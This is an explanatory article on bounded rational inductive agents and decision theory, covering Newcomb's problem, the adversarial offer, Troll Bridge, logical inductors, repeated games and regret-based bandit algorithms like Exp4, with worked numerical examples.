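Suppose an option's payoffs, in the rounds where the agent takes it, are random in this sense with means μ_t. Suppose also that fast methods can find the option and compute the means. Then, in the long run, a BRIA's average reward is at least the average of μ_t.

The proof follows the earlier argument about digit hypotheses, using hypotheses that recommend the option and promise slightly less than its mean. The agent's choice of test rounds is itself a selection rule, so the definition of randomness ensures that the average payoff in the tests approaches the average mean, a step the earlier argument had to assume. The record of each such hypothesis therefore grows without limit. Because the agent chooses the test rounds within its own time limit, the payoffs must be random relative to that limit and not just the slightly lower limit for hypotheses.

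A hypothesis can recommend a different kind of option in each round. Suppose odd rounds offer a digit of pi, even rounds offer the product of two digits, and every round also offers a sure 0.3. If the digits behave like independent coin tosses, the product is 1 only a quarter of the time. A hypothesis can recommend the digit in odd rounds and the sure 0.3 in even rounds, with means of 0.5 and 0.3, so a BRIA must average at least 0.4. If it cannot predict the digits, it can do this only by making those choices in almost all rounds. An expected-utility maximiser with the right credences would make the same choices, but the BRIA does so without any credences about digits.

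Selection rules are a fairly weak test of randomness. The mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 that a sequence can pass any list of such rules even though, at every point, it has had at least as many 1s as 0s. For binary payoffs, Oesterheld and colleagues therefore also consider Claus-Peter Schnorr's definition, which is based on betting. A gambler starts with $1 and may stake part of the money on each digit at even odds. The digits are random if no betting strategy within the time limit can win an unlimited amount.

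A BRIA must average at least 1/2 on such digits too. If its average fell short infinitely often, the tests of some digit hypothesis would turn up too many 0s, and a gambler could profit by betting on 0 in those rounds. For example, if 55 percent of the digits in 1,000 tests were 0s, a gambler who staked 10 percent of their current money on 0 each time would turn $1 into about $150.

### Coins, dice and unknown odds

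We need not assume that truly random payoffs, such as coin tosses, pass these tests. Suppose that whenever the agent takes a certain option, its reward is drawn independently from a distribution whose mean a fast method can compute. The law of large numbers then implies that, with probability 1, the average payoff in any infinite series of tests approaches the average mean. The rest of the proof is the same, so a BRIA almost surely earns at least the average mean in the long run. If the choice is between a sure 0.3 and a bet that pays 1 when a die shows 5 or 6, a BRIA learns to take the bet, which is worth 1/3 on average.

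The mean must be efficiently computable, but nobody has to know it. Suppose a coin has a 70 percent chance of heads on every toss, and nobody has told the agent. The class contains a hypothesis that recommends betting on heads and promises 0.69 every time, because a program can print that number. An agent whose estimate stayed below 0.69 would have to test this hypothesis, and the tests would support it. A program that just prints the right number made it impossible to define the best act in a single decision, but here it helps the agent learn, because repeated tests can distinguish it from programs that print the wrong number.

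The requirement matters more when the odds change from round to round. For example, each day could bring a new map, and a lottery could pay 1 with probability equal to the fraction of that map's routes that are shorter than some length. Estimating that fraction could take too long for any hypothesis in the class. The agent must still earn at least the value of the best lottery whose mean some hypothesis can compute, but the theorem guarantees no minimum based on the true odds.

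### Extending the auction to longer plans

These results concern the reward of the current round, and Oesterheld and colleagues' auction gives a hypothesis no credit for later rewards that its advice makes possible. Older auction systems do give such credit. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, trace these systems to John Holland's "bucket brigade" and Eric Baum's "Hayek machine", in which small programs bid for the right to act. They place BRIAs in the same tradition and describe a general scheme in which bids cannot exceed wealth and the winner pays its bid to the previous winner instead of to a central account.

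For example, suppose a program pays 0.3 for the right to act and does preparatory work that earns nothing by itself. If the next program pays the first 0.5 to take over and then collects a reward of 0.6, the first gains 0.2 and the second 0.1. The scheme could also handle the choice between 0.5 and 0.6 in which taking the 0.6 reduces later rewards to 0.1, because programs would then bid less for the right to act. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose this scheme without testing it in experiments.

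A forum post, *The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, explains why it is hard to extend the BRIA auction in this way. If programs buy one action at a time, one program can ruin another's plan by slightly outbidding it for an essential step. The auction could instead sell a series of actions as a package, but then it needs a rule for when another program later offers more for the rest of the package. If the owner may refuse such offers, a program that is rich at the start can buy very long packages cheaply and use the income to keep all others out.

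If the owner must sell to anyone who offers more than the original price, a sensible program can lose money on average. In the post's example, an action leads to a coin toss that yields a reward of 15 on heads or 5 on tails, so the action is worth 10, and a sensible program pays 10 for it. After heads, a "hyena" program buys it for slightly more than 10 and collects the 15. After tails, the hyena offers nothing, and the sensible program collects the 5. The sensible program therefore receives about 7.5 on average, for an average loss of about 2.5.

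Bidding less does not solve this, because the hyena's price falls too. At an original price of b, the sensible program receives (b + 5)/2 on average, so it breaks even only if b is 5. The agent might then prefer another action worth 6. After heads, several competing hyenas would bid the price up towards 15 and remove most of the problem, but one well-informed program without rivals is enough to cause it. The post suggests letting the sensible program's bids depend on the coin. That program would then have to track details that do not affect which action is best.

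Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a working auction of the older kind in *Economy of Minds*. Its bidders are copies of one language model with different instructions, and each winner pays the previous one. A newcomer's bid is set just above its highest rival's, which guarantees it one test. On a set of mathematics problems, groups of copies that were each limited to short answers solved 57.0 percent in the best run and 43.9 percent on average. The same model working alone without that limit reportedly solved 51.9 percent, so the auction did not reliably beat it.

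On questions about company finances, the full system averaged 52.5 percent. It averaged 48.0 percent without the auction and 26.0 percent without new variants to replace failed bidders. In this experiment, replacing failed bidders mattered much more than the auction.

Qi and colleagues' system builds on Baum's work, and no implementation of the BRIA auction itself appears to have been published. Their system charges every bidder a regular rent and deletes those whose wealth falls below zero, so a good bidder with an unlucky start can disappear permanently. In the BRIA auction, such a bidder's allowance would eventually pay for another test.

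## What happens when the environment predicts the agent?

A logically omniscient agent would do well in the pi bet, and the only objection to requiring omniscience there is that no real agent has it. The objection can be stronger when an option's value depends on a prediction of what the agent will choose, because in some of these decisions, assuming the agent is logically omniscient leads to a contradiction.

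### The simplified adversarial offer

Oesterheld and colleagues show this with the simplified adversarial offer. The agent is a deterministic program that chooses between a sure 1/2 and a risky option. The risky option pays 1 if the program, when run on this problem, chooses the sure 1/2, and pays 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent is logically omniscient and always takes the better option. It knows its own program, so it knows what the program will choose. There are two cases:

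- The program takes the sure 1/2. The risky option is then worth 1, and the agent knows this, so it takes the risky option.
- The program takes the risky option. The risky option is then worth 0, and the agent knows this, so it takes the sure 1/2.

In both cases the agent does the opposite of what it knew it would do, so no deterministic agent can follow Bayesian decision theory here. The contradiction resembles the liar paradox, in which the sentence "This sentence is false" can be neither true nor false.

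A faster computer would not help the program. The bettor on pi could compute the digit with enough time, but a program that tried to find its own choice by running itself would have to run itself again inside that run, and so on without end. If the program reaches a choice by some other method, the rules of the offer make that choice the wrong one.

The problem arises when both options are given a value and the choice depends on those values. As long as the program takes the sure 1/2, the rules imply that the risky option is worth 1. But the program can never get that 1, because the risky option's value drops to 0 if the program takes it.

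Oesterheld and colleagues call the offer extreme and unrealistic, and chose it because it is simple. But in games between rational players, one player likewise tries to predict the other's action, and the other may gain by acting differently than predicted. If both players are computer programs, each might even know the other's code.

### How a BRIA learns to take the sure 1/2

A BRIA avoids the contradiction because it estimates only the reward of the option it takes. Suppose it faces the simplified adversarial offer in every round. A hypothesis that always recommends the sure option and promises 1/2 always keeps its promise. As with the sure-payment hypothesis in the pi bet, the agent must therefore average at least the promised 1/2 in the long run. The risky option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, so continuing to take it in 10 percent of rounds would lower the average to 0.45.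 The share of rounds in which the agent takes the sure option must therefore approach 100 percent.

Another hypothesis might recommend the risky option and predict a reward of 1. An agent that estimates its reward at 1/2 rejects this hypothesis in every round and has to keep testing it. Each test yields 0, because the environment predicts the agent's choice in that round, and in a test round the agent chooses the risky option. If the agent tests in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the 20 tests in the first million rounds reduce its total reward by 10, out of a possible 500,000.

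The sure option is also the best choice under bounded optimality, since a program that always takes it earns more than any program that sometimes doesn't. But that standard relies on a designer to choose the program, and Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the designer could face the same paradox if the environment predicted the designer.

### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have argued about predicted choices since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle known as Newcomb's problem. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very accurate predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

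Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its choice as evidence about the world and picks the option with the highest expected utility conditional on choosing it. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, an agent that takes one box can expect 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. An agent that takes both can expect 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. Under this theory, the agent should take one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

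Causal decision theory considers only what the choice can cause. The opaque box is already full or empty, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case, so the theory recommends taking both.

A BRIA learns to take one box. Dividing the payoffs by $1,001,000, the largest possible amount, puts them on its reward scale. With a perfect predictor, taking one box guarantees a reward of about 0.999, while taking two pays about 0.001. A BRIA must earn at least the guaranteed reward on average. If the predictor makes random, independent errors in 10 percent of rounds, one box pays about 0.90 on average and two boxes about 0.10. The BRIA still learns to take one box, by the result about random payoffs.

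In this respect a BRIA chooses as evidential decision theory recommends, but it does so without calculating expected utilities. Oesterheld and colleagues know of no formal account of how an evidential decision theorist should assign the conditional probabilities that such problems require. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) suggests a practical way to assign them, by observing similar agents facing the same decision and recording what they see, choose and receive. A BRIA's tests produce this kind of record about the BRIA itself.

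The result depends on the predictor responding to the agent's choice in the current round. Suppose the predictor instead assumes that the agent will repeat its previous choice. A hypothesis can then work out the opaque box's contents from the previous round, recommend taking both boxes and promise exactly what they hold. Because that promise is always kept, a BRIA must learn to take both boxes in almost every round. The opaque box is then almost always empty, so the agent earns about 0.001 a round, whereas an agent that always took only the opaque box would earn 0.999. The same short-sightedness leads a BRIA to take 0.6 now even if doing so spoils all later rounds.

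### The causal decision theorist's objection

A causal decision theorist can object that a BRIA learns from a biased comparison, like the agent that tested one policy on good problems and another on bad ones. In Newcomb's problem, the agent tries one box in rounds where the opaque box is nearly always full, and both boxes in rounds where it is nearly always empty. Within any single round, both boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, taking one box is auspicious but not efficacious, meaning that it is a sign of a good result but doesn't bring it about.

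Agents that take one box usually leave with a million dollars, and defenders of that choice ask why causal decision theorists are not rich if they are so rational. Oesterheld and Conitzer report James Joyce's reply that causal decision theory makes the best of the agent's situation, which includes whether the money is in the box. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a causal decision theorist conclude that the sign of rationality is how much wealth an agent creates in the long run, not how much it ends up with. By that measure, an agent that takes both boxes does better, because it adds $1,000 to whatever the predictor has left.

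Causal decision theorists cannot easily ask evidential decision theorists, in return, why they aren't rich. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, David Lewis considers a predictor who rewards people for choices that are irrational by the standards of evidential decision theory. He argues that such a predictor is impossible, because once the predictor convincingly announces a reward for a choice, making that choice is evidence of getting the reward, and so the choice is rational by those standards.

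Oesterheld and Conitzer argue against causal decision theory differently, with a case in which its followers choose to lose money. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75 percent of the time. A purchased box therefore contains $3 with probability 0.25, so the buyer loses 25 cents on average.

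A causal decision theorist will still buy a box. Each box contains money if the seller predicted that the buyer would not choose it. She predicted that the buyer would choose at most one box, so at least one is full. The buyer's credences that each box is full therefore add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or more. By causal reasoning, the buyer values that box at $1.50 or more and expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying it for $1.

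In a longer version, the seller offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. On Monday, a causal decision theorist expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He loses 20 cents for certain, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the seller would need to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance if she put a little over $2 in the boxes instead of $3. Most people are at least somewhat predictable, even when it puts them at a disadvantage. One online rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly won 61 percent more often than it lost in about 2.2 million rounds. A deterministic program cannot be unpredictable to a seller who knows its code.

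In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defends causal decision theory by asking how the predictor works. If it relies only on statistical patterns in people's behaviour, Neal recommends taking both boxes. He argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts. On a functionalist view of the mind, a sufficiently accurate simulation would also be conscious, so the person choosing cannot tell whether they are the original or the simulation. A simulated person's choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so causal decision theory can then recommend taking one box.

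Neal's argument is about people, but the simplified adversarial offer is similar, because the environment runs the agent's program. The dispute remains open for a predictor that is fairly accurate without running a copy of the agent. A BRIA that learns to take one box with such a predictor meets the BRIA criterion, but this cannot settle the causal objection, because the criterion leaves the rewards of untaken options undefined. Oesterheld and colleagues leave them undefined on purpose, because defining them can lead to contradictions.

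Anyone who uses those rewards has to explain how an agent could learn them. Demski discusses a small version of Newcomb's problem in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, with $1 in one box and a possible $10 in the other. An agent that takes one box and finds $10 can keep believing that taking both would have given it $11. It sees only what its actual choice pays, so that belief may never be corrected, even if the predictor is perfect.

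### Why a logical inductor's probabilities do not settle the choice

A bounded agent could also take credences from a logical inductor and choose the option with the highest expected utility. Oesterheld and colleagues considered this design and credit Scott Garrabrant with pointing out that it fails because the agent must judge options it will not take.

Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 each day, for a utility of 0.5 or 1. It uses a logical inductor to estimate its expected utility conditional on taking each amount, then takes the amount with the higher estimate. It ought to learn to take the $10, but there is a logical inductor with which the agent takes the $5 every day.

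In this market, one trader starts with most of the wealth and places conditional bets, which the market refunds if the condition turns out false. It bets that the agent's utility will be 0.5 if it takes $5 and close to 0 if it takes $10. Other traders have too little money to move these prices much. The agent sees the prices and takes the $5. The trader's bet about the $5 is correct, and its bet about the $10 is refunded because the agent did not take the $10. The trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

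This does not violate the definition of a logical inductor, because no trader can profit from correcting the false price if the agent never takes the $10. The unconditional prices may all be nearly right. Suppose the price of "the agent takes $10" is $0.0001, and the price of "the agent takes $10 and its utility is 1" is $0.00001. The conditional credence that the agent's utility is 1 if it takes the $10 is the second price divided by the first, which is 0.1 when it should be 1. Yet the second price is wrong by less than a hundredth of a cent.

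A BRIA cannot make this mistake forever. Its hypothesis class includes one that recommends taking the $10 and promises a reward of 1. An agent that estimates 0.5 must test this hypothesis to keep rejecting it, and every test yields the promised reward.

We can repair the other agent in a similar way by making it explore, taking each option with some small probability. Bets about the $10 then sometimes count, and the trader that undervalues it loses money. The agent learns to take the $10 except when it explores. But some options are too dangerous to try even once. Demski notes that an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroyed the world. A BRIA also has to test its hypotheses, so it is safe only where no single choice can do lasting damage.

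Exploration also fails if the reward depends on what the logical inductor predicts. Let the agent's utility be

(amount taken + 100 × credence that the agent will take $5) / 1,000.

An agent that reliably takes $5 gets (5 + 100)/1,000 = 0.105, while one that reliably takes $10 gets 10/1,000 = 0.01. The logical inductor cannot predict when the agent will explore, so its credence is the same whichever option the agent then tries. Taking the $10 therefore always gives 0.005 more than taking the $5 in these comparisons. The agent learns to take the $10 and misses the much larger reward for predictably taking the $5. A BRIA also learns to take the $10 when the predictor predicts that it will repeat its last choice.

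Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor if the agent also randomised or did something that looked random.

### Troll Bridge

Exploration gives the agent at least some experience on which to base its conditional credences. The Troll Bridge problem suggests that an agent that reasons logically can still go wrong. Demski explains the problem in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10 to it, and staying on its side is worth 0. A troll under the bridge will blow it up, for a utility of −10, if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, the troll does this only if the agent crosses and its system of logic contains a contradiction.

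The agent looks for proofs about what each action leads to, then takes the action with the highest utility it can prove. It decides not to cross because of the following argument, which it can carry out in its own logic:

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if it has also found a proof that crossing leads to something better.
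3. Crossing cannot lead to both, so the agent's logic contains a contradiction.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to −10.
5. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10.

Löb's theorem states that a logical system that can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true" can also prove the claim itself. The agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to −10, so it does not cross. If its logic is consistent, the bridge was safe. The proved statement is still true, but only because "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up" counts as true in logic whenever the agent does not cross.

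Demski does not blame this agent for not crossing, since a system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot prove that the bridge is safe. Strangely, though, the agent is certain that crossing would end in disaster, when it should only be unsure.

The mistake becomes more serious if the agent has credences and can weigh risks. Conditional expected utilities are undefined for an action with credence 0, so Demski's agent follows an extra rule, to cross if its credence that it will cross is 0. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule. If the agent is 99 percent sure that it would cross for a good reason, crossing seems to be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But the agent can again prove, by a version of the same argument, that crossing leads to −10, and it will refuse to cross if it gives credence 1 to whatever it has proved. It would refuse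 even if the explosion reduced its utility by only a millionth of a unit.

This version assumes that the agent's credences respect every proof, but Demski says they need only respect the proofs the agent can find. An agent that uses a logical inductor and explores might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then stop when it finds the argument. Demski omits the proof of this last claim.

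This argument does not arise for a learner that does no logical reasoning. If the troll blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses as a test, the BRIA criterion permits two outcomes. An agent that starts out crossing and estimates the highest possible reward is right every time, so it has no hypothesis left to test. An agent that starts out staying on its side sees the bridge explode in every test and may keep rejecting the advice to cross. Demski regards this as a different and less troubling problem because the result depends on where the learner starts, whereas in the original Troll Bridge problem the agent refuses to cross whatever its initial beliefs.

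The problem is awkward for evidential decision theory. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski argues that any agent can be Dutch-booked if its beliefs about what an action would lead to differ from its conditional expectations. This favours the evidential view, but evidential agents refuse to cross. Demski proposes keeping these beliefs and conditional expectations equal in practice without calculating one from the other. A proof that crossing is bad would then not automatically make the agent refuse, so step 2 of the argument would fail. Demski had not yet constructed such an agent.

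### Two agents that predict each other

In a game, each player is part of the other's environment. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 0.75 each if both cooperate and 0.25 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each player gets 0.25 more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

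Oesterheld and colleagues prove what they call a folk theorem about BRIAs that play such a game repeatedly. It uses each player's maximin payoff, the most that a player can guarantee with a single fixed choice. Here it is 0.25, because a player who cooperates might get 0 and a player who defects gets at least 0.25. For any two classes of hypotheses, and any mixture of outcomes that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs on average, there are two BRIAs covering those classes whose play settles into frequencies as close to that mixture as we like. Conversely, any two BRIAs that cover at least the simplest hypotheses must each earn at least their maximin payoff in the long run.

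Mutual cooperation gives both players a reward of 0.75, which is more than 0.25, so BRIAs can come to cooperate in almost every round. The proof shows this with a pair of agents that coordinate their tests. In the illustration below, both agents always estimate 0.7.

| What happens | Share of rounds | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate, with no test | 96% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
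| Player 1 tests cooperating, player 2 defects | 1% | 0 | 1 |
| Player 1 tests defecting, player 2 defects | 1% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Player 2 tests cooperating, player 1 defects | 1% | 1 | 0 |
| Player 2 tests defecting, player 1 defects | 1% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each player earns 0.735 on average, so neither overestimates its reward. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1 earns only 0.25 when tested. Its record falls by 0.75 each time, so the agent is allowed to keep rejecting it. The record of any other hypothesis that promises more than 0.7 falls by at least 0.45 per test. The players choose the test rounds at random, independently of the hypotheses, so no hypothesis can avoid a bad record by making large promises only in the other rounds. The tests can be as rare as we like, but in this construction they never stop, so play only comes close to full cooperation.

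A causal decision theorist will see the same bias here as in Newcomb's problem. In 96 percent of rounds the other player cooperates, and defecting would have earned the agent a reward of 1. The agent never finds this out, because the other player always defects during the agent's tests. The usual folk theorems for repeated games explain cooperation by fear of later punishment, but that fear plays no role here because a BRIA considers only the reward of the current round.

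The theorem allows BRIAs to cooperate but does not guarantee it. A pair could also defect together in 99 percent of rounds and cooperate together in the rest, because this gives each player an average of 0.255, just above the maximin payoff. The theorem also allows unequal results. If both players cooperate in half the rounds, and player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates in the other half, player 1 averages 0.875 and player 2 averages 0.375. If different people designed two BRIAs without coordinating the agents' tests, the pair might end up at any of these outcomes or never settle into fixed frequencies.

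### A bet on a logical coin

*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* discusses a case in which learning a logical fact seems to make an agent choose worse. A reliable predictor asks the agent for $100 if the 1,000th digit of pi is even. If the digit is odd, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been even. Before computing the digit, an agent with credence 1/2 in each case would choose the policy of paying when asked, which is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average. Once the agent learns that the digit is even, paying just costs it $100, so it refuses if it updates on each new logical fact and then maximises expected utility. The forum post suggests judging policies by their average payoff over a sequence of similar problems. Paying has the higher average over consecutive digits of pi, but refusing does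 over a sequence of only even digits, although the agent faces the same request in both. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study several versions of updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned such facts. The agent that refuses has updated its credence about the digit correctly, so the case raises the question of whether good updating is always enough for choosing well.

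## Why not require low regret instead?

Machine learning theorists usually judge an agent by its regret, which is the reward a comparison policy would have earned minus what the agent earned. Regret bounds can limit how much an agent loses in a given number of rounds, which the BRIA criterion does not do. But the usual definition requires a definite reward for every option, even those the agent doesn't choose. Also, when the environment predicts the agent, lower regret can mean lower reward. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy keeps regret as the standard but changes what the agent is compared with.

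### Regret against a set of experts

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes the usual setting. It is a multi-armed bandit problem with K options, in which N experts give the agent advice before each choice. They play the same part as hypotheses in the theory of BRIAs, except that they promise no rewards. After T rounds, the agent's regret is

R_T = total reward of the best expert − the agent's expected total reward.

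The best expert is the one with the highest total over all T rounds, so nobody can identify it until the end. The expectation averages over the agent's own random choices. An agent is Hannan-consistent if its average regret, R_T/T, goes to zero.

The repeated pi bet fits this setting well, because each digit is the same whether or not anyone bets on it. Suppose the sure payment varies between 0 and 1, and the experts are a thousand rules of the form "take the digit if the sure payment is below s", with s = 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. If the digits are pseudorandom, the best rule in the long run has s close to 1/2. A Hannan-consistent agent must eventually earn as much per round as that rule, and so must a BRIA.

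### How Exp4 keeps regret low

Exp4 is an algorithm that achieves this. Its name stands for exploration, exploitation, exponentiation and experts, according to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019). The version in *Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Fixed Expert Advice* (2023) uses losses, where a loss is 1 minus the reward. If each expert recommends a single option, it works as follows:

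1. Start every expert with an estimated total loss of 0.
2. In each round, draw an expert at random, with probability proportional to e^(−η × estimated total loss), where η is a small positive number.
3. Take the option that this expert recommends and observe the loss.
4. Divide the loss by the probability that the agent would take this option in this round. Add the result to the estimated total of every expert that recommended the option.

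Dividing by the probability makes up for the losses that the agent doesn't see. Suppose the agent takes the digit with probability 0.2, and the digit is 0, so taking it gives a loss of 1. The agent adds 1/0.2 = 5 to the estimate if it takes the digit and nothing if it doesn't, so on average it adds 0.2 × 5 = 1, which is the true loss.

Suppose η = 0.1 and two experts start with equal weight, one recommending the digit and the other the sure payment. If the agent takes the first digit and it is 0, the digit expert's total rises by 2. That expert's weight drops from 1 to e^(−0.2), about 0.82, and the agent follows it with probability 0.45 in the next round.

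With a suitable η, the expected regret is at most

√(2TK ln N).

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) proves a bound of this order, and the constant follows from a comparison in *Explore no more* (2015). For the thousand rules in the pi bet, the bound after a million rounds is about 5,257, or 0.005 per round. After 100 rounds it is about 53, more than half the maximum possible earnings, so it is of little use for early choices.

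The bound grows slowly with the number of experts. Using a million instead of a thousand would raise it only to about 7,434, because each observation counts for all the experts that recommended the same option. Computation is the larger obstacle, since Exp4 updates a weight for every expert in every round. The bound also becomes infinite if there are infinitely many experts with equal starting weights, whereas the BRIA auction handles infinitely many hypotheses by admitting them gradually.

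### An agent that cannot hide its choice

Exp4's guarantee allows the environment to react to earlier rounds, but the current round's rewards must not depend on the agent's random draw in that round. A deterministic agent makes no random draw. In the simplified adversarial offer, where the risky option pays 1 only if the environment predicts that the agent will refuse it, such an agent has a regret of 1/2 in every round. If it takes the sure 1/2, the risky option would have paid 1. If it takes the risky option, it gets 0 when it could have had 1/2.

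Hannan consistency compares the agent with fixed experts, none of which picks the better option every time, but the agent still fails to meet it. Suppose one expert always recommends the sure option and another always recommends the risky one. An agent that takes the sure option in a share q of rounds earns q/2 a round, while the experts earn 1/2 and q. Its average regret is the larger of 1/2 and q, minus q/2, which is never less than 1/4. The agent can reach 1/4 only by taking each option half the time, and it then earns 1/4 a round. An agent that always takes the sure option has twice as much regret but also earns twice as much.

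Random choice removes the regret if the predictor has no access to the agent's random bits. Suppose the agent's program chooses each option with probability 1/2, and the predictor runs a copy of it with its own random bits. The risky option then gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, whatever the agent does. Both options are therefore worth 1/2 on average, and the agent has no regret.

Even so, the agent could earn more. If it took the sure option with probability 3/4, its expected reward would be 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. But the risky option would then be worth 3/4, so the agent's regret would be 3/16.

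### Must a rational agent be able to randomise?

Oesterheld and colleagues object here for the same reason they object to random testing: they think rationality should not depend on being able to randomise. In practice, an adversary could hardly predict an artificial agent that randomises. The adversary would need the agent's source code, the exact state of its machine, and any random input it receives, for example from video or a hardware random-number generator. But Oesterheld and colleagues want a theory of choice to assume as little as possible about the decision problem, and they find it odd for a theory to rely on unpredictability usually being available at present.

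A deterministic program that repeatedly faces the simplified adversarial offer will fail to be Hannan consistent whatever it does, so its failure does not show that it reasoned badly. This is a serious objection to using Hannan consistency as a standard for every bounded agent.

A defender of the low-regret requirement can reply that random bits are easy to generate and that leaving them out is a design mistake. Randomising can also be useful for other reasons. Suppose an opponent puts $1 in one of two boxes and the agent may open one. An opponent who can predict the agent's choice will always put the dollar in the other box, but an agent that tosses a coin in private wins 50 cents on average. As Kosoy (2024) notes in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a random choice can be strictly better than every deterministic one if we judge choices by their worst case.

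The BRIA criterion allows an agent to randomise but does not require it. The disagreement is therefore about whether an agent that cannot randomise, or has no reason to, can still count as rational.

### When the lowest regret gives the lowest reward

Random bits do not help with another of Oesterheld and colleagues' objections, which uses a variant of Newcomb's problem. Let p be the probability that the agent takes option 1. The environment knows p and sets the rewards as follows:

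- Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2.
- Option 2 pays p/4 more than option 1.

The agent gets the extra p/4 only when it takes option 2, which it does with probability 1 − p. Its expected reward is therefore

1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4.

Option 2 always gives at least as much reward as option 1, so regret compares the agent with an expert that always recommends option 2. That expert earns 1/4 + 3p/4. Subtracting the agent's expected reward leaves a regret of p²/4.

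| p | Option 1 pays | Option 2 pays | Agent's expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The agent's reward and regret both rise with p. Minimising regret means setting p = 0 and earning 1/4, although an agent with p = 1 earns 3/4. The agent with p = 1 has regret because option 2 would have yielded 1, but no agent can earn that 1, since taking option 2 more often lowers p. A Hannan-consistent agent must bring its average regret, the average of p²/4, down to zero, so its average reward falls to 1/4. A deterministic BRIA gets 3/4 whenever it takes option 1, so by the result about guaranteed payoffs it must learn to earn at least that much.

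A causal decision theorist may welcome the advice to take option 2. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore add a version in which both options give a reward of 1/4 + p/2. Every agent then has zero regret, even though an agent that always takes option 1 earns three times as much as one that never does.

Low regret also rules out cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, each round of cooperation adds 0.25 to a player's regret against an expert that always defects. Two Hannan-consistent players must therefore end up defecting in almost every round, with an average payoff of about 0.25 each per round, whereas two BRIAs can come close to 0.75.

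### Choosing a different comparison

Kosoy calls the goal behind this kind of regret "modest". The agent only has to ensure that no fixed option would have been consistently better in the rounds as they occurred. The comparison does not account for how a different policy would have changed those rounds.

Kosoy's work nevertheless starts from regret, because regret lets us state what an agent should achieve before we ask how it reasons. We can then look for an algorithm that meets the standard, whether or not it uses logic or resembles human thought. This approach challenges logical induction, whose criterion concerns the profits of imaginary traders. If nobody can make those trades with the agent, the agent needs some other reason to care about them, such as the calibration that comes with resisting the traders. If a notion of regret favours bad choices, Kosoy's approach is to refine the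 notion.

Her refinement uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world. In one of her examples, an algorithm sets a city's traffic lights each day. Residents make a fixed number of leisure trips on average, some to the beach and the rest to the cinema, but how they divide these trips changes unpredictably and may depend on the lights. A hypothesis can specify the average total and leave the division open. Such a hypothesis assigns each option a set of possible probability distributions over outcomes, called a credal set.

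The agent judges each option by its worst case, the lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls, and the agent knows only that the chance of drawing red is between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet that pays $100 on red is worth $40 to it, and so is the same bet on black. A Bayesian with a single credence must value the two bets at $100 in total. Kosoy points out that people usually value each of these bets less than a similar bet on an urn they know is half red.

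Let V* be the highest worst-case reward that any option has under the true hypothesis. The new regret is

T × V* − the agent's expected total reward.

In the simplified adversarial offer, one true hypothesis is that the sure option gives a reward of 1/2 and the risky one gives a reward between 0 and 1. V* is then 1/2, and a deterministic agent that always takes the sure option has no regret.

The definition also gives a different answer in the Newcomb variant if we treat each value of p as a separate option, as Kosoy's framework allows. The best value is p = 1, which earns a reward of 3/4, so an agent with p = 1 has no regret and an agent with p = 0 has regret of 1/2 per round. A causal decision theorist can still object that this gives the agent credit for the predictor's response.

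### Updating a partial hypothesis

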